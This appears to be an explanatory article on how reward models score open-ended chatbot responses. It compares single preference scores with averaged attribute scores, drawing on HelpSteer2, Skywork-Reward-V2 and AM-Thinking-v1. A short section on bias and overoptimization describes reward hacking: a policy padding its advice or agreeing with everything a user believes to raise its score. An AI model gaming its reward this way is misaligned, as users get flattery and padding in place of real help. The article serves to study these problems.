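# Scoring open-ended AI responses with reward models: combined quality scores and reward-model bias

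## How responses without a checkable answer are scored

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Chatbot developers use it late in training, once a language model can already hold a conversation. A short program can score the responses to some requests, but for many others no program can, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how good each response is. Researchers disagree about how the reward model should produce its score. It can give one overall judgement, average separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, or grade against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

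### What a program can grade

Suppose one user asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The answer is 5,050. A program can pull the final number out of the response, compare it with 5,050 and return 1 or 0. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write this reward as

$$r_{\text{ver}}(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y) \equiv a(x)],$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, ans(y) the answer extracted from it and a(x) the reference answer. For computer code, a set of unit tests can do the same job, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes.

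Now suppose another user wants advice on a letter to a brother she has not spoken to in six years. This request has no a(x). One good response might suggest that she apologise first, and another that she leave out the old quarrel. A third response could be fluent and warm but quite wrong for her situation. Such responses are non-verifiable, meaning that no program, test or reference answer can check their quality. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) lists several things this quality depends on, namely factuality, relevance, completeness, organization and style. Open-ended responses also tend to succeed in part, as *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes, so a pass-or-fail score would lose much of what a reader notices.

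Even in mathematics, many questions lack a simple answer that rules can verify. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 60.3% of the mathematics items in a set of real exam questions had a single-term numerical answer that rules could verify. For items drawn from many subjects, the share was 45.4%. The remaining items can still be checked, because every question in the data came with a reference answer, but the answers were long and loosely structured. They averaged 34 to 54 words in the mathematics test sets, compared with one word in GSM8K, a common benchmark of school arithmetic. Rules also miss correct answers written in another form. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that has "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours".

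A language model given the reference answer can often close this gap. When Su and colleagues had two different language models judge whether responses matched the reference, the Cohen's kappa between their verdicts was above 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). So the two percentages measure how many of the questions that have answers simple rules can handle. The letter has no reference answer, so better matching would not help to score it.

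In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on checkable problems improved conversational responses, but much less than training on chat prompts with a reward model did. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with 5,000 prompts per run and the same optimizer throughout, and measured conversational quality by a length-corrected win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2. The untrained model scored 4.3%. Training on mathematics with a program as grader raised the score to 29.9%, while training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. Training on mathematics with the reward model raised it only to 34.3%, so the reward model alone was not enough. The benchmark's judge was also a language model, and some of the gap may come from preferences it shares with the reward model. Length and formatting do not fully explain the gap, since the chat-trained model still led by 77.0%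 to 62.8% on a second benchmark that discounts both.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, which here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The training program draws prompts from a dataset, and the policy writes one or more responses to each.
2. The reward model reads the prompt with each response and returns a score. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the score usually covers the response as a whole, so a 600-word letter gets one number.
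3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the score one would expect on that prompt. The result is the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update.
4. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Then the loop starts again with the updated policy. The policy's responses change as training goes on, but the reward model usually stays the same, so late in a run it may be scoring text quite unlike anything in its training data.

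Left alone, this loop would chase the score wherever it led. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the starting model π_ref. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. It equals zero when the two models are identical. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write some response, that response contributes ln 10, about 2.3, to the average. With β at 0.04, this is a penalty of about 0.09 points of reward, so the response's reward must be at least that much higher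 to offset it.

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which leaves it less room to pursue reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports a β of 0.04, Su and colleagues used 0.01, and Yin and colleagues set it to zero. These values are hard to compare directly because a β that imposes a heavy penalty when rewards run from 0 to 1 has little effect when they run from 0 to 100.

There are several ways to get the baseline in step 3. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains an additional network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work) and the group supplies its own baseline. In the form that *DAPO* (2025) gives, the advantage of response i is

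$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Say the policy writes four responses to the letter request and the reward model scores them 1, 7, 7 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 3, so the advantages are −1.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 1.00. The update pushes hard against the first response, slightly towards the middle two and more firmly towards the last. (This standard deviation divides by four. Dividing by three, the other common convention, gives −1.44, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice among the things that affect the estimate.)

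The two responses that scored 7 get the same advantage, even if a careful reader would prefer one of them. *LLM-as-a-Coach* describes this as an information bottleneck that gets worse near the top of the scale, where many satisfactory responses share the maximum score. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences. If the scores had been 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the advantages would have been −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A gap of a tenth of a point, which could easily be noise in the reward model, would then move the policy about as strongly as the gap of several points did before. Adding the same constant to all four scores doesn't change the advantages, which is convenient given how developers train most reward models.

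### Two ways to train a reward model

Developers typically start from a pretrained language model and add a layer that turns its internal representation of the finished response into a number. The human data they fit this number to varies.

A preference reward model learns from choices. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and the developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives it in the form usual for reward models:

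$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that people prefer the first response is a logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores it two points lower.

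Only the difference enters the formula, and so the scores are not fully determined. Take any function f(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and define new scores r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). Then

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + f(x) - r(x,y_2) - f(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Adding the same constant to a reward model's scores for every response to a prompt changes neither its predicted preferences nor its loss. A model that scores two responses at 4 and 2 fits the data exactly as well as one that scores them at 104 and 102, and it may use a different offset on the next prompt. In practice, the offsets may be fairly sensible because all prompts share the network's weights, but this loss doesn't constrain them. A score of 4 on one prompt therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better response than a score of 2 on another.

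In principle, the offset f(x) does not harm the training objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by f(x) have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective. The offset adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward on a given prompt, so it cannot favour one policy over another. GRPO removes the offset when it subtracts the group mean. The offset does cause problems when someone compares scores between prompts, for instance by keeping every response in a mixed dataset that scores above 5. Su and colleagues standardized rewards bounded between 0 and 1 over a batch of different prompts. Doing the same with Bradley–Terry rewards would carry their offsets into the advantages as noise.

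The limitation comes more from the data than from the formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require both responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. It argues that comparisons across prompts can even improve annotation, because the differences in quality tend to be larger and so easier to judge. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, the scores would be determined except for one constant added to all of them, which a convention can set. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to sum to zero. But if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's, as *ResponseRank* (2025) observes. It is also unclear whether people can sensibly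 judge a piece of family advice to be better than a sorting function.

A regression reward model learns from numerical ratings that annotators give to responses. Training minimizes the squared error (r(x,y) − rating)², so if the annotators gave a 4 and the model predicts 3.2, the loss is 0.64. Adding a constant to every prediction changes the loss, since accurate predictions moved up by a point would all be wrong by a point. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 0 to 4 for *HelpSteer2*, an NVIDIA dataset, on five attributes of each response, including helpfulness, correctness and coherence. They argue that a response their regression model scores 4 is better than a response to a different prompt that it scores 2, and that ratings carry more information than only a choice between two responses.

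That claim depends on annotators understanding the scale in the same way, which seems to have taken work. Agreement on helpfulness in the dataset started at a kappa of 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and stricter quality control, which included keeping only the three annotators who agreed most on each response, and to 0.791 after the team dropped samples on which annotators still differed widely. The team removed about half of all annotations in the process. The later *RLBFF* paper, which shares several authors with *HelpSteer2*, replaces rating scales with yes-or-no questions, partly because people differ on what separates a 3 from a 4. Regression does give a scale that applies across prompts, but the scale is consistent partly because the dataset leaves out cases where people disagreed.

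### Bias, hacking and overoptimization

Both kinds of model estimate quality from a limited sample of human judgements, and both make errors. More data can average out random errors, but systematic errors are more serious because training can push the AI further and further towards responses that are scored too highly.

Reward-model bias is a systematic tendency to reward some feature of a response more or less than it adds to quality. For example, longer responses are more helpful on average, so a reward model trained on preferences may learn to reward length even when it doesn't improve the response. The bias is present in the reward model before any policy is trained against that model.

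Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it stands for, or even while lowering that quality. A policy might score higher by padding the advice about the letter, or by agreeing with everything the user believes about her brother. The policy does not need to intend to cheat, because the update raises the probability of any response that scored above the baseline, whatever the reason for its score.

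Overoptimization is the stage of training when the reward keeps rising but true quality falls. Lambert attributes the risk to the reward being at best a proxy for what people want. Developers usually try to prevent overoptimization with a KL penalty. The reward rises both before and after this stage begins, so developers need a measure of quality that the policy was not trained on to detect it.

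## The case for one overall preference score

When people choose between two whole responses, they weigh accuracy against clarity and tone. People who favour a single score argue that a reward model trained on many such choices should learn this trade-off, so developers don't have to decide how much warmth makes up for a missing fact.

Averaging separate scores requires deciding how much each one counts. Suppose one response to the woman writing to her brother gets 4 for correctness and 2 for tone, and another gets 3 and 4. With equal weights, the second wins, 3.5 to 3. If correctness counts for three quarters of the total, the first wins, 3.5 to 3.25. No fixed weights suit every request, since tone matters far more in this letter than in an answer about a medicine's dose. A person comparing responses can change the weights from prompt to prompt without stating them.

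Comparing responses is also often easier and more reliable than assigning each one a number, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning. In its account, the resulting score represents whatever the annotators were reacting to, for the kinds of responses they saw, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not assume that human values are really a single number.

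### Ratings and choices for the same responses

For a long time, researchers could not tell whether choices or ratings produce the better reward model, because public datasets had no well-matched data of both kinds. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added choices to the ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. Three to five annotators read each prompt with two responses and rated both on the five HelpSteer2 attributes. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but could not declare a tie.

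The choices showed differences that the ratings did not. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The team then trained reward models on each kind of data, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The overall score averages accuracy over four categories. One category, Chat-Hard, pairs great responses with merely good ones.

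| Training method | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 85.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch came out nearly level, at 93.0 and 92.7. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training did worse, probably because it ignores how strongly people preferred the winner. The scaled version multiplies the loss on each pair by that strength, m, which runs from 1 to 3:

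$$\mathcal{L} = -\,m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here y_c is the response people chose and y_r the one they rejected. If the model scores the rejected response one point higher than the chosen one, the loss is 1.31 for a slight preference and 3.94 for a strong one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether training uses all the information in it.

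Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. The team trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on the preferences with the scaled loss, which gave a score of 93.7. A technique called ExPO raised the score to 94.1 by moving the network's weights further in the direction they had changed between the first model and the second. The resulting model ranked first among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. The preferences seem to have added information beyond the ratings, because when the team converted the old ratings into pairs and trained on those instead, the score was 92.9, no better than that of the initial helpfulness model.

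The comparison between the first two rows is the most direct evidence for using a single score. Training on helpfulness alone beat training on all five attributes, 93.0 to 92.4, and removed the need to weigh attributes that might conflict.

However, this says less about averaging than it seems to. To turn five predictions into one score, the team tried weights from −1 to 1 for every attribute and kept those that did best on RewardBench itself. That search included the option of putting all the weight on helpfulness, so the weighted sum can hardly be what cost 0.6 points. Perhaps learning to predict five ratings made the network slightly worse at predicting helpfulness, or perhaps the gap is noise. The five-attribute model was also ahead on Chat-Hard, which Wang and colleagues consider the category closest to what their annotators judged. (All the scores in the table are somewhat generous,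 since the team also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model.)

Collecting one overall preference score can still involve deciding in advance how to weigh different qualities. NVIDIA told its annotators to settle trade-offs by prioritizing instruction-following, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, so they were partly applying a ranking they had been given. They still had more freedom than a fixed formula allows, because they could judge how badly a response failed on each quality.

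### From the reward model to the policy

Wang and colleagues used the reward model that scored 94.1 to train a policy, again starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. The policy generated four responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response was the average reward of the other three.

They tested the policy on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which a GPT-4 model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4. The policy's score rose from 55.7 to 85.0. This was the highest score as of 1 October 2024, ahead of GPT-4o at 79.3. Its responses on another benchmark grew 27% longer. Extra length probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose too, from 38.1 to 57.6.

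It is hard to say how much of this result is due to the reward model. PPO with the same reward model reached only 58.6 on Arena Hard, so the choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. The team did not run REINFORCE with a five-attribute reward, which would have been the natural test of the single score. They ran PPO with an older reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, and that policy scored 49.3. But the older reward model started from an earlier Llama and was much weaker on RewardBench, at 88.8, so the two PPO runs differed in several ways.

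RewardBench scores were also becoming a poor predictor of how well policies perform after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

### More comparisons, and cleaner ones

Defenders of a single score can attribute any shortcomings to the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and used 26 million of them to train eight reward models ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. They kept the standard Bradley–Terry objective and focused on the labels.

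The curation had two stages. In the first, language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, which qualities a user would want and how to judge that pair. Human annotators used these notes, along with search engines and language models, to check some of the labels. The team then trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and looked for human-checked pairs that it got wrong. They pulled similar pairs from the unchecked pool and had language models label them, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

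The second stage used no human annotators. The team trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it as a filter. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges.

The main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Skywork's previous 8-billion-parameter model, built on the same Llama model, averaged 69.1, so most of the improvement probably came from the data. The new model also worked better for reinforcement learning. A Llama-3.1-8B policy averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after fine-tuning on example responses. Reinforcement learning with an earlier Skywork 8-billion-parameter model lowered that average to 31.6, while the new model raised it to 40.9.

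Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version of the dataset gave no improvement over training on the small initial set alone. After curation, training on about 290,000 pairs was enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also addresses data quality, by weighting the training examples, because preference data are noisy and often come from language-model judges.

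One of the smaller experiments by Liu and colleagues is awkward for the argument for a single score, which it is meant to support. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on desired qualities and how to judge the case, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools as well. A bare choice between two responses is the judgement that is supposed to contain the trade-off, but it helped least. Although the finished model returns one number, its best labels came from people who had written criteria to work from.

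### Where single-score models stand in 2026

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, in which the reward model usually has to pick the one right response out of four. The main Skywork model ranked first with a score of 84.1, and a judge model with 72 billion parameters came second with 82.1.

A year later, researchers still treat Skywork-Reward-V2 as the main single-score model to compare against, though it no longer has the highest scores. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that Skywork averages 85.6 across RewardBench 2 and two other benchmarks, while the paper's best new judge model, with 27 billion parameters to Skywork's 8 billion, averages 86.2. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also claims a higher RewardBench 2 score than Skywork's, using a hybrid of rubric grades, an overall score and programmatic checks.

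The single-score approach may still have room to improve. Liu and colleagues trained an experimental version after adding back discarded pairs with their labels reversed. By their own figures, it averages 88.6 on the three benchmarks that *Skill-RM* uses, higher than the judge's average. These comparisons don't include AI companies' internal reward models, so the strongest single-score model may well be one that nobody outside those companies has tested.

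Another advantage of a single score is that it takes little computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring a response takes about as much computation as generating one token (a word or part of a word), while a judge model that writes an explanation can need hundreds of tokens. The difference becomes large when a training run scores many responses to every prompt. However, a reward model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily produce a good policy. Malik and colleagues found that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

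### Objections and replies

Critics say that the score cannot be interpreted. Wang and colleagues concede this for Bradley–Terry models. Their best one gave RewardBench responses scores between −33.5 and 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. This need not be a problem for reinforcement learning, which compares responses to the same prompt. A regression model trained on helpfulness alone also returns one number but keeps the annotators' scale, so having a single score isn't what makes the scores hard to interpret. The objection is stronger for developers who want to find out what went wrong with a response.

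A more serious worry is that one number doesn't show why a response won. A preference label doesn't record which quality decided the choice, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this lets detail or politeness gain weight even where they are irrelevant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, points out that annotators may also reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong.

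The evidence partly supports this. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks in the Skywork work, includes a hard condition in which style favours the wrong response. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter reward model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* chose the right response 47.8% of the time in this condition, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The main Skywork model scored 86.5%, so better data can apparently remove much of the problem without splitting the score. Asking models for reasons may not help. When Wang and colleagues trained models to write out the annotators' justifications before naming a winner, the models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for models trained only to name the winner. But they had only about 6,600 examples, and they caution that other data might give a different result.

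The objection that annotators' disagreements disappear is harder to answer. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of tasks on which even the three closest annotators were far apart, and excluded the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero. Putting the first group back lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, which defenders can cite as evidence that the filtering helped. But benchmark pairs tend to have a clear winner, as Liu and colleagues noticed in several test sets, so benchmark scores may not reflect what the filtering removed. They also doubt whether one reward model can capture the full range of human preferences. In their early experiments, which they describe as under-studied, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models pick up superficial cues such as text format.

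## The case for scoring several qualities and averaging them

Supporters of separate scores argue that a single number doesn't show which qualities of a response are strong or weak. Suppose a reward model gives one draft of the letter to the brother 3.4 for helpfulness, 3.6 for correctness and 1.5 for coherence. The developers can see that the draft is muddled, whereas a single score of 2.8 would tell them only that it is mediocre. During training, they can also check which score accounts for a rise in the reward.

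This thinking led to NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Wang, Dong and colleagues (*HELPSTEER*, 2023) call it "intellectually unsatisfying" to train on people's preferences without asking what makes a response helpful. They also think this approach takes more data and computation than it should and lets a model learn the wrong lesson, such as that long responses are good.

Regression scores also have the practical advantage of using the same scale for all prompts. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes using a reward model of this kind to score machine-written conversations and discarding those below a fixed threshold. NVIDIA also compared helpfulness scores on machine-written prompts with scores on prompts from real users, and took the lower scores on the real prompts as a sign that they were harder. Neither step would be reliable with Bradley–Terry scores, because those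 can be offset by a different amount for each prompt.

### Five ratings per response

Annotators for both HelpSteer datasets rated every response on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. These are the two ends of each scale in the HelpSteer2 guidelines:

| Attribute | What annotators rated | 0 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | Misses what the user wanted entirely | Fully in the spirit of the request |
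| Correctness | Accuracy and completeness | Wrong, invented or irrelevant throughout | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Clarity and consistency | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear, with no contradictions |
| Complexity | Difficulty of the language | A child could follow it | An expert in the field could have written it |
| Verbosity | Length, given what the prompt asks for | As short as possible | Particularly long or wordy |

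Helpfulness and correctness overlap a good deal. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating, and correctness covers missing information as well as errors. Annotators also gave a pass-or-fail rating for safety, but the reward model does not predict it.

Users nearly always want more helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but the right amount of complexity and verbosity depends on the reader. To show this, Wang and colleagues asked their 2023 model what gravity is, once at low complexity and once at high. The simple response, which suits a child, calls gravity a force that pulls everything together and mentions the tides. The complex one brings in the curvature of spacetime and suits a physics student.

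Averaging all five HelpSteer2 ratings can favor a longer response over a more helpful one, as an example from the guidelines shows. The prompt gives a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. The response "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2, in the same order. The short response has the higher average on the first three attributes, 4 to 3.67, but the longer one has the higher average on all five, 2.8 to 2.4.

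With its first dataset, NVIDIA's team asked its trained models for the maximum score on all five attributes. With HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues got better responses by asking for 2 on complexity and verbosity. Responses in HelpSteer2 were about three times as long, so asking for maximum verbosity would have meant asking for much wordier responses than before.

### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

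HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. NVIDIA kept only the users' messages, removed prompts that were not in English or contained code, and sampled evenly across about 1,000 topics. The two responses to a prompt always came from different sources. Most responses came from NVIDIA's own language models, and about 6% came from human writers.

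Around 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses through the data company Scale AI. At least three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that roughly one response in five needed the extra pair. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better response would get clearly higher ratings.

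Even after NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations, annotators agreed much less about coherence (kappa of 0.428) than about the other two qualities that developers average, helpfulness (0.791) and correctness (0.793). Some of this gap probably arises because the average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, and when almost every response is clear, small disagreements lower kappa substantially.

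Splitting quality into five ratings does not by itself produce a good reward model, and the quality of the data seems to have mattered more than the list of attributes. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B base model on several datasets and tested the results on RewardBench. The model scored 88.8 with HelpSteer2 but only 66.1 with the first HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes and about 37,000 rated responses. The first HelpSteer had one annotator per response, weaker responses and a narrower range of prompts. Training on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of plain preference choices, gave a higher score of 73.9.

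### From the last token to five numbers

As a language model reads a prompt and response, it builds a long list of numbers for every token. The HelpSteer2 reward models use the list for the token that ends the response, because it can reflect everything that came before. A linear layer turns this list, h, into five scores, each of which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h:

$$s_a = w_a \cdot h, \qquad a \in \{\text{helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity}\}$$

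In NVIDIA's largest version, Nemotron-4 340B Reward, h contains 18,432 numbers, so the five sets of weights contain about 92,000 numbers in total, compared with about 340 billion in the rest of the network.

Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model is less likely to mistake length for quality if it must also predict verbosity. NVIDIA likewise writes that regression models that predict several attributes separate real helpfulness from length better than models trained on comparisons do.

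Scoring verbosity separately could plausibly keep length from influencing the helpfulness score, but nothing in the training enforces this. Both scores are computed from the same h, and the helpfulness score will draw on length if the annotators favoured long responses, because doing so reduces its error. HelpSteer2's annotators barely did (the correlation between their verbosity and helpfulness ratings was 0.06), so the protection against length bias may come mainly from the ratings rather than from the separate verbosity score.

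NVIDIA supports the claim with RewardBench scores, on which Nemotron-4 340B Reward came first in June 2024 with 92.0. But the models it beat differed in size and training data. A cleaner test would train two models on the same helpfulness ratings, train one of them to predict verbosity as well, and score both on pairs in which the worse response is longer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* makes a similar comparison between training on helpfulness alone and training on all five attributes, and helpfulness alone did slightly better. But RewardBench isn't designed to measure length bias, so the question is still open.

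An experiment with the first HelpSteer provides some evidence that separate labels are useful. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on responses labelled with their attribute scores, so that users could later ask for responses with the scores they wanted. They then repeated the training, leaving out one attribute each time. Every removal lowered the model's score on MT Bench, a test of conversational quality on which a GPT-4 judge gives up to 10 points. The full model scored 7.54, compared with 7.07 without the verbosity label and 6.92 without correctness.

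Removing the helpfulness label raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 0.561 to 0.575. The team takes this as a hint that training for helpfulness alone can reduce accuracy somewhat. This is weak evidence, however, because removing the verbosity label lowered the score more (to 0.522) than removing the correctness label did (to 0.547). In addition, the labels in this experiment were instructions to the language model, not rewards.

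### From five numbers to one

Reinforcement learning needs one reward per response, so developers have to combine the scores. NVIDIA suggests a weighted sum for Nemotron-4 340B Reward. Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench. The weights for their 70-billion-parameter model were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Because the verbosity weight is negative, the wordier of two responses gets a lower reward if their other scores are equal.

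When they went on to train policies, they kept the first three weights and dropped the last two. They call the result the goodness score:

$$G = 0.65\, s_{\text{help}} + 0.8\, s_{\text{corr}} + 0.45\, s_{\text{coh}}$$

They chose these weights because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. In the song example, "No" gets a goodness score of 7.6 and the full sentence gets 6.95.

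The weights in the goodness score add up to 1.9, so helpfulness makes up 34% of the total weight, correctness 42% and coherence 24%. A plain average would give each a third. The difference matters when a response is accurate but poorly written. Suppose one response gets 3.0 for helpfulness, 3.5 for correctness and 2.4 for coherence, and another gets 3.0, 2.8 and 3.4. The second response is clearer and has the higher plain average, 3.07 to 2.97, but the first is more accurate and has the higher goodness score, 5.83 to 5.72, because a point of correctness counts about 1.8 times as much as a point of coherence.

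Using RewardBench to choose the weights brings back the overall judgement that separate scores were meant to replace. Each RewardBench prompt comes with one response marked as better, and those labels determined how much correctness counts relative to coherence. Dropping the verbosity weight also removed the explicit penalty for length, so only the helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores could discourage padding when the policies were trained.

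A little algebra shows how close this is to a single-score model. With fixed weights c_a, the combined score is

$$\sum_a c_a\,(w_a \cdot h) = \Big(\sum_a c_a w_a\Big) \cdot h.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, which is what a reward model with a single output computes. The five ratings can still help during reward-model training because they influence h, and developers can inspect each score separately. But once the weights are fixed, the policy trains on a reward that a single-output model could also have produced.

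### The plain average in AM-Thinking-v1

Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025) used the simplest version of this method in *AM-Thinking-v1*. They work at Beike, a Chinese property platform, and in May 2025 they released a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on the open model Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned it on about 2.84 million example responses, then applied reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward.

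When a program could check the response, as with mathematics and code, the reward was 1 or 0. Instructions such as "use fewer than 100 words" were scored the same way, and a response received a 1 only if it met every requirement.

For everything else, a reward model gave three scores, and the reward was their plain mean:

$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{S_{\text{help}} + S_{\text{corr}} + S_{\text{coher}}}{3}$$

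The reinforcement learning had two stages. The first used 32,000 mathematics prompts and 22,000 coding prompts, all of which the fine-tuned model solved sometimes but not always. When progress levelled off, the team removed the prompts that the model now always solved and added 15,000 general-chat prompts and 5,000 instruction-following prompts. The averaged reward therefore affected training only in the second stage.

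Both stages used GRPO with 16 responses to each prompt. GRPO usually standardizes rewards within each prompt's group of responses, so one training run can use both pass-or-fail rewards and averaged scores, even if their scales differ. Standardizing also means that summing the three scores would give the same advantages as averaging them.

The team also removed the KL penalty to allow larger changes to the policy. That seems riskier when a learned model estimates quality than when a program checks the answer, because the policy can exploit the learned model's errors and nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point. The second stage did use a quarter of the first stage's learning rate, which makes each update smaller.

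The finished model scored 92.5 on Arena-Hard, just below the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 93.2 and further behind Qwen3-235B-A22B at 95.6. This shows that the recipe is compatible with a good chat model, but not how much the averaged reward contributed. Ji and colleagues do not compare the mean with any other way of combining the scores, and they give no Arena-Hard score from before they added the chat prompts. They also do not name the reward model. A HelpSteer-style model is a reasonable guess, because the three scores have the same names as HelpSteer attributes.

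### The same average from a judge model

The plain mean was still in use in 2026. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained small language models to answer open-ended prompts and to predict the scores their answers would get. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model, rated each answer from 0 to 9 on the five HelpSteer2 attributes.

Quality made up 70% of the reward and was the mean of the judge's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. The other 30% depended on how closely the model's predictions matched the judge's scores. It was (1 − d/9)², where d is the average error in points across all five attributes. For example, an answer that the judge scores 7, 6 and 8 has a quality of 0.78. If the predictions are off by one point on average, the second part is 0.79 and the total reward is 0.78.

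This way, the model has to predict complexity and verbosity accurately, but it isn't rewarded for making its answer more complex or longer for its own sake.

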